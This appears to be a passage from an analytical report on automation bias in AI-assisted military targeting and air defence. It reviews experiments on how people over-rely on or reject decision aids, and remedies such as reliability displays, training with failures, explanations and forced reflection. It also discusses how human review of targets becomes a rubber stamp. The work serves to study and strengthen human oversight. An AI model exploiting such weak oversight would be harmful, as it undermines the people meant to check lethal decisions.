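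The comparison with human officers is a strength of the experiment. If it had used only an AI adviser, a low approval rate might just have meant that participants disliked bombing. That dislike could be equal in both groups, so the difference in approval between them reflects how participants regard the source of the advice.

But the experiments measured willingness to approve strikes, not whether approval was correct, so a count of approvals can't distinguish good judgement from algorithm aversion. Approving fewer of the aid's strikes is good judgement if the aid picks worse targets than human officers do, and algorithm aversion if its targets are just as good or better.

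Approval rates also cannot rule out over-reliance on the aid. Suppose that 60 of every 100 recommended strikes are justified, and that officers approve 90 of the 100 when human analysts recommend them and 80 when the aid does. The officers trust the aid less than they trust the analysts, but they still approve at least 20 unjustified strikes on its recommendation. To show that officers rely on the aid too little, researchers would need cases in which they know which strikes are justified.

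The larger gap at high collateral damage could arise because officers demand more certainty when more civilians are at risk, even if they have no special fear of machines. Suppose an officer will approve a strike with little collateral damage if at least 70% sure of the target, but requires 90% if many civilians are nearby. The officer considers human analysts 92% reliable and the aid 85% reliable. With the same opinion of the aid in both cases, the officer would approve the low-damage strike on either source's recommendation, but the high-damage strike only on the analysts' recommendation.

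The same reasoning can explain why more detail closed the gap. If details about the target raise the officer's confidence in the aid from 85% to 91%, that confidence meets the higher threshold too. According to the abstract that Schneier reproduced, explanations also led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. That would be an improvement if it helped them separate good targets from bad, but equal approval rates do not show that it did, because details can also make a wrong target more convincing.

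Shereshevsky treats the finding with caution because it comes from a single study with clear limits. His main criticism is that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without testing it, that officers will approve an AI's recommendations without scrutiny. The experiments are a good reason to drop that assumption, but a weaker reason to assume that officers will scrutinize the recommendations.

### Why the same people might defer in a targeting cell

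The trainees in Australia could see the stranger's hands clearly in most clips and had nothing else to watch. Students in the flight simulator also had the evidence in view, but they were busy with the joystick. Visible evidence protects people from automation bias only while they are looking at it, so an operator who follows six video feeds may come to depend on labels that a trainee watching one feed can ignore.

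A warning does not seem to be enough either. Researchers in both experiments told participants that the aid could be wrong. The experiments differed more in how reliable the aid then proved to be. The flight monitor was nearly always right, while the Australian labels may have been wrong as often as right. An operator whose aid has worked well for months is in much the same position as the students, even after a briefing like the trainees'.

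The prospect of killing civilians made Israeli participants demand more of the AI than of human officers. But Belgian cadets still leaned towards an AI's view in dilemmas about civilian deaths, and Holbrook's participants mostly sided with a robot that gave random advice when deciding whether to fire a missile. High stakes may make people want more evidence without giving them any way to get it. An officer who sees only the aid's summary can refuse the strike but cannot check whether the target is right.

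These experiments also had no quota for how many targets staff should approve. Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI that finds 50 in a day. He worries that armed forces will carry out far more strikes, even lawful ones, because they no longer run short of targets. Having more targets need not make each review careless, since a force with 50 new ones a day loses little by rejecting a doubtful one. But commanders create pressure to approve targets if they judge staff by the number approved.

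Davis Vanguard's *Automated Warfare Raises Alarms Over AI-Driven Targeting in Gaza* (2025) repeats what an Israeli officer told The Guardian about using Lavender. The officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target "at this stage", reviewed dozens a day and felt he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The Israeli military says that being listed in the Lavender database is not sufficient grounds for an attack, and the officer's phrase "at this stage" could mean that there were other checks.

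If his account is accurate, lack of time may not fully explain the 20-second reviews. Sixty of them take 20 minutes, so unless other duties filled his day, he could have spent longer on each target. He may have had nothing more to examine, or may have seen so few mistakes that checking seemed pointless. A participant who judges a dozen clips with frequent wrong labels has no time to come to see checking as pointless.

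## Interface and training changes that alter how people follow advice

An officer who sees no point in checking recommendations might check more of them if the display made checking easier, or if training had shown that the aid makes mistakes. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly in laboratories and without a strict time limit. A useful change makes people follow wrong advice less often without making them reject much more of the right advice, and it has to work in the time they have.

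When an aid is usually right, rejecting more of its correct advice can lower overall accuracy even if people also catch more of its errors. The person in the earlier invented example decides correctly 95% of the time when the recommendation is right and 50% when it is wrong, which gives 90.5% overall with a 90% reliable aid. Suppose a training course raises the 50% to 70% but makes the person warier, so the 95% falls to 90%. Overall accuracy drops to 88%, because right recommendations are nine times as common as wrong ones. With this aid, a 20-point gain on wrong advice offsets a loss of only about two points on right advice. A commander might still accept the lower accuracy if the course prevented the most harmful mistakes, such as firing on friendly aircraft.

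### Telling users how reliable the aid is

Some armies have considered a rifle-mounted device that identifies friendly soldiers. It sends a laser signal to a distant figure, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. Enemies, civilians and friendly soldiers with broken transponders all give no reply, so the soldier aiming the rifle still has to judge which of these the figure is.

Suppose that 20% of friendly soldiers fail to reply. The meaning of silence then depends on who is in the area.

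| People in the area | Share of silent figures who are enemies |
|---|---|
| 50 enemies, 50 friendly soldiers | 83% |
| 20 enemies, 80 friendly soldiers | 56% |
| 20 enemies, 40 friendly soldiers, 40 civilians | 29% |

Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a Canadian defence research report, describes an experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands on a simulated combat identification device. Participants who believed the device was reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. But they found its reliability hard to estimate from experience. When the researchers told them the true figure, their trust and reliance became more appropriate.

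The researchers judged what was appropriate using the response criterion from signal-detection theory. They calculated how much evidence an ideal shooter would demand before firing, given the share of enemies and the payoff for each outcome, and compared this with what participants did. Under this method, relying too little on the device is a fault, so participants could not have scored well by ignoring it. Bryant does not report decision times or separate rates for following wrong feedback and rejecting right feedback.

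Soldiers can learn a reliability figure before a mission, so using it should add almost no time to their decisions. That makes it one of the more promising remedies for decisions that take a few seconds, although Bryant does not describe any test with different time limits.

A single figure may not be enough, however. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), a study of mine detection, explains that designers usually set target-recognition software to miss few targets, even though it then raises many false alarms. If such software misses 2% of mines but raises an alarm for 30% of harmless objects, an operator needs to know both rates to judge how far to trust an alarm or the absence of one.

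Designers can also show reliability on the screen. In a later experiment that Bryant describes, participants distinguished friends from enemies better when the display showed a symbol that faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined the device's reliability with its identification instead of showing them separately. Perhaps a combined display lets people take in both at once.

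Showing people how confident the aid is in each recommendation has had less encouraging results. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 people imperfect advice in a target-detection task and found them more willing to comply with a highly confident expert aid. Greater compliance helps only if the aid is right more often when it is confident. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people chose between two plans for an unmanned vehicle and received advice that was right 75% of the time. Confidence information did not help them use the advice more accurately.

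### Holding people accountable

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to check it first. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins cites this experiment in an Arizona State University thesis as evidence that accountability can improve performance.

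Professional pilots responded differently. *Automation bias* reports a flight-simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in which holding pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so a researcher's instructions may add little. The same is probably true of officers who approve strikes.

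Accountability can also encourage people to follow wrong advice if their superiors blame them more for wrongly overruling the computer than for wrongly following it. Suppose an officer thinks a recommendation is 75% likely to be wrong, so following it is three times as likely to be a mistake as overruling it. If the penalty for wrongly overruling the computer is more than three times the penalty for wrongly following it, the officer is still safer following the advice, even though it is probably wrong.

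None of these studies compared the effects of accountability under short and long time limits. Accountability gives people a reason to check but no extra time, so it seems unlikely to help much when a proper check takes longer than the limit.

### Letting trainees see the aid fail

A warning that an aid can fail may have less effect than seeing it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had participants supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that people who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks.

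Manzey and colleagues tested this further with 88 engineering students on a version of the same task. The students could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, which clearly contradicted the aid when it was wrong. The researchers warned everyone that the aid was imperfect and told them to check it. Half the students saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before giving another wrong one.

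| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 right diagnoses | After 20 right diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Had seen the aid fail | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The difference between the totals was statistically significant, but it is based on only 11 errors. Almost all of it comes from the students who saw 5 correct diagnoses. The two groups hardly differed after 20 correct diagnoses, so the protection may wear off, though the numbers are too small to tell.

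The students' checking gives some reason to think the protection lasts. Those who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and this did not decline significantly over two hours. Their trust in the aid recovered slowly as it gave correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. They also did not take significantly longer to order a repair. Manzey and colleagues do not report whether these students rejected more correct diagnoses.

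Seeing failures does not always work so well. Many of the Australian trainees in the weapon-operator experiment said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. Their labels were probably wrong about half the time, whereas the life-support aid was usually right and the students could find out when it was not. This suggests that instructors should show trainees failures about as often as they will meet them in service, and teach them how to recognise each kind. Trainees could learn to reject an aid that fails too often in training.

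The life-support task had no strict time limit. A clock showed how long each fault had lasted, but students decided when to order a repair. In another experiment with the task, people with the same type of aid took an average of 21 seconds to identify a fault. A limit of a few seconds would have prevented many of the checks that experiencing failures encouraged students to make.

### Giving more or less help

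In one experiment, Manzey and colleagues compared three aids to test whether people stay more alert when the computer does less. All three gave the same diagnosis of each fault. The first left the repair to the participant, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out those actions once the participant approved. The 56 engineering students were split into four groups of 14, one of which had no aid. Each aid gave a long run of correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

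| Type of help | Average time to identify a fault | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and automatic repair after approval | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |

Students almost never rejected correct advice. With each aid, they identified nearly 100% of the faults that it diagnosed correctly, compared with 91% for the group without an aid. But only 24 of the 42 students with an aid correctly identified the fault that the aids misdiagnosed, compared with 13 of the 14 without one.

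Reducing the amount of help did not significantly reduce these errors, although with groups of 14 the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 30 percentage points. Other experiments have found that wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong status information. Manzey and colleagues cite one by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in which pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft did worse when the aid also recommended what to do. In the life-support task, even the aid that helped least gave a finished diagnosis, so leaving the repair to the students may have come too late to make them question the diagnosis.

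Automatic repair saved about seven seconds per fault, partly because students with this aid checked less. On the most complex faults, they tended to skip the adjustments needed to tell apart two possible causes. Unlike students with the other aids, they also did not improve at stabilising the system by hand. An armed force that automates the steps after a decision may therefore save time but leave its operators less prepared for a breakdown.

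In the same experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Students who noticed the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent about the same time as when the aid was right.

In the experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation immediately after the final decision and asked the students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them but could not report them correctly, and three of these said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much too low. Only one student knew the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

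Opening a reading is therefore weak evidence that someone checked it properly. If a targeting system only requires an officer to open an image and tick a box, it can record every check as complete even when the checks were ineffective. Asking the officer to enter what the image shows before seeing the computer's label might work better, but it would take longer.

### Explanations and forced reflection

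An explanation can speed up a check by showing the operator where to look. In the earlier model, an operator needs 2 seconds to read a recommendation and 10 more to check it, which exceeds the 10-second limit. If the aid adds the reason "descending towards the ship", the operator needs another 2 seconds to read it but only 3 to compare it with the altitude display, for a total of 7. If the reason is "matches hostile flight patterns", no single instrument can confirm or refute it. The operator would then need 14 seconds to read everything and make the full check, and one without that much time may find the recommendation more convincing without having checked it.

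Even an easily checked reason can mislead. If an aid classifies an aircraft as hostile because it is descending, the operator can confirm the descent without confirming that the aircraft is hostile, since airliners also descend.

Experiments fit this distinction between explanations people can check and those they can only believe. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a difficult answer much easier to check. People had less reason to use an explanation that took a lot of effort.

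The vehicle-planning experiments used the more useful kind of explanation. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) describes displays that show how the software weighed each vehicle's capabilities and which vehicle it ranked higher. Participants can compare this information with the mission's requirements. As noted earlier, more information of this kind has helped people use advice more accurately without slowing them down. But according to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), most earlier research on transparency and related influences used aids that diagnose a situation rather than recommend an action. A diagnosis may be easier to check than a recommended weapon.

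Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) and concluded that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users but often do not improve their decisions. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. So an explanation that makes people more willing to accept a recommendation, as in the Israeli targeting experiments, does not necessarily help them judge it.

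Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 participants by having them answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These methods reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who dislike a delay may look for ways around it, particularly if they use the system all day.

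Forced reflection can also make people reject correct advice, as happened with the veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the advice. Counting only the wrong advice they rejected would have overstated the benefit.

A fixed delay might encourage checking because people would gain nothing by accepting advice early. Manzey and colleagues discuss a life-support experiment by Lorenz and others (2002) in which the most automated aid waited a fixed time for a veto before starting repairs. Participants using this aid spent more time checking it than those whose aid only made recommendations, although strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret.

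An armed force could easily impose a one-minute wait before an attack on a building that has stood in the same place for years, but not when a missile will hit the ship in 20 seconds. Having people answer before they see the advice can fit a shorter limit, but it leaves less time to consider the advice. Of these remedies, a known reliability figure, earlier training and a display that can be checked quickly seem the most likely to work within a few seconds, because they add little or nothing to the time each decision takes.

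### Can human review keep up?

Writers on military AI disagree about whether such changes can make human review effective when armed forces find and attack targets much faster. Lauren Kahn, who led the comparison of West Point cadets with the public, thinks armed forces are well placed to make review effective. But she warns in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) that simply putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. Effective review depends on how an armed force tests its systems, writes its procedures and trains its people, which it controls more than most civilian organisations do.

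The life-support experiments offer some of the best support for this view, because a single experience of failure improved checking without measurably slowing people down. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands' result also supports it, and an armed force could easily provide the information they gave participants. The West Point result is consistent with it too, but nobody has established that training caused that result.

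Kahn also points out that human control is not always desirable. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because correcting the flight computer makes a crash more likely. The Navy can see whether each launch succeeds, so it can learn how far to trust the computer. Targeting staff often do not find out whether the person they attacked was a combatant, which makes it harder to justify trusting a targeting system as much.

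A 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their current model of human oversight while using AI to select targets at machine speed. It says existing review processes were not built for the pace of the war with Iran, which averaged one strike every 86 seconds on its first day. It also warns that questioning the computer's reasoning can use up the time the computer saves.

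An armed force could still review each target carefully at a high tempo, for much more than 86 seconds, if it hired enough reviewers. Ten minutes of review for each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours of work, or about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. That is roughly the size of the targeting cell that the 18th Airborne Corps ran with Maven, so hiring the reviewers would cancel much of the saving in staff.

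The experiments give stronger evidence for the article's view. In the life-support task, 18 of 42 students followed a wrong diagnosis although they had no deadline, and most of them had opened all the readings. If people miss mistakes even then, more reviewers may not be enough. In the alien-medicine puzzles, people who saw the advice first agreed with faulty advice more often when they worked against timers. An air defence operator has ten seconds to identify an aircraft, and extra reviewers cannot lengthen that time.

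Some judgements are hard to divide among more people. According to the War on the Rocks article, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser consider whether it would be wise. The article's example is an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also involved in secret ceasefire talks. A junior reviewer could spend an hour checking that the commander is in the building and still not know about the talks. If only a few senior people know enough to make that judgement, they may become the bottleneck however many reviewers the force employs.

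The article proposes a second AI to challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds, rather than an end to human review. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the second system flags 60 of these along with 90 of the 900 right ones. Staff would review 150 cases instead of 1,000, which at ten minutes each would take 25 hours instead of 167. But 40 wrong recommendations would go unflagged, and staff who relied on the flags would have little reason to check them. If both systems used the same outdated satellite images, the second would probably miss many of the first one's mistakes.
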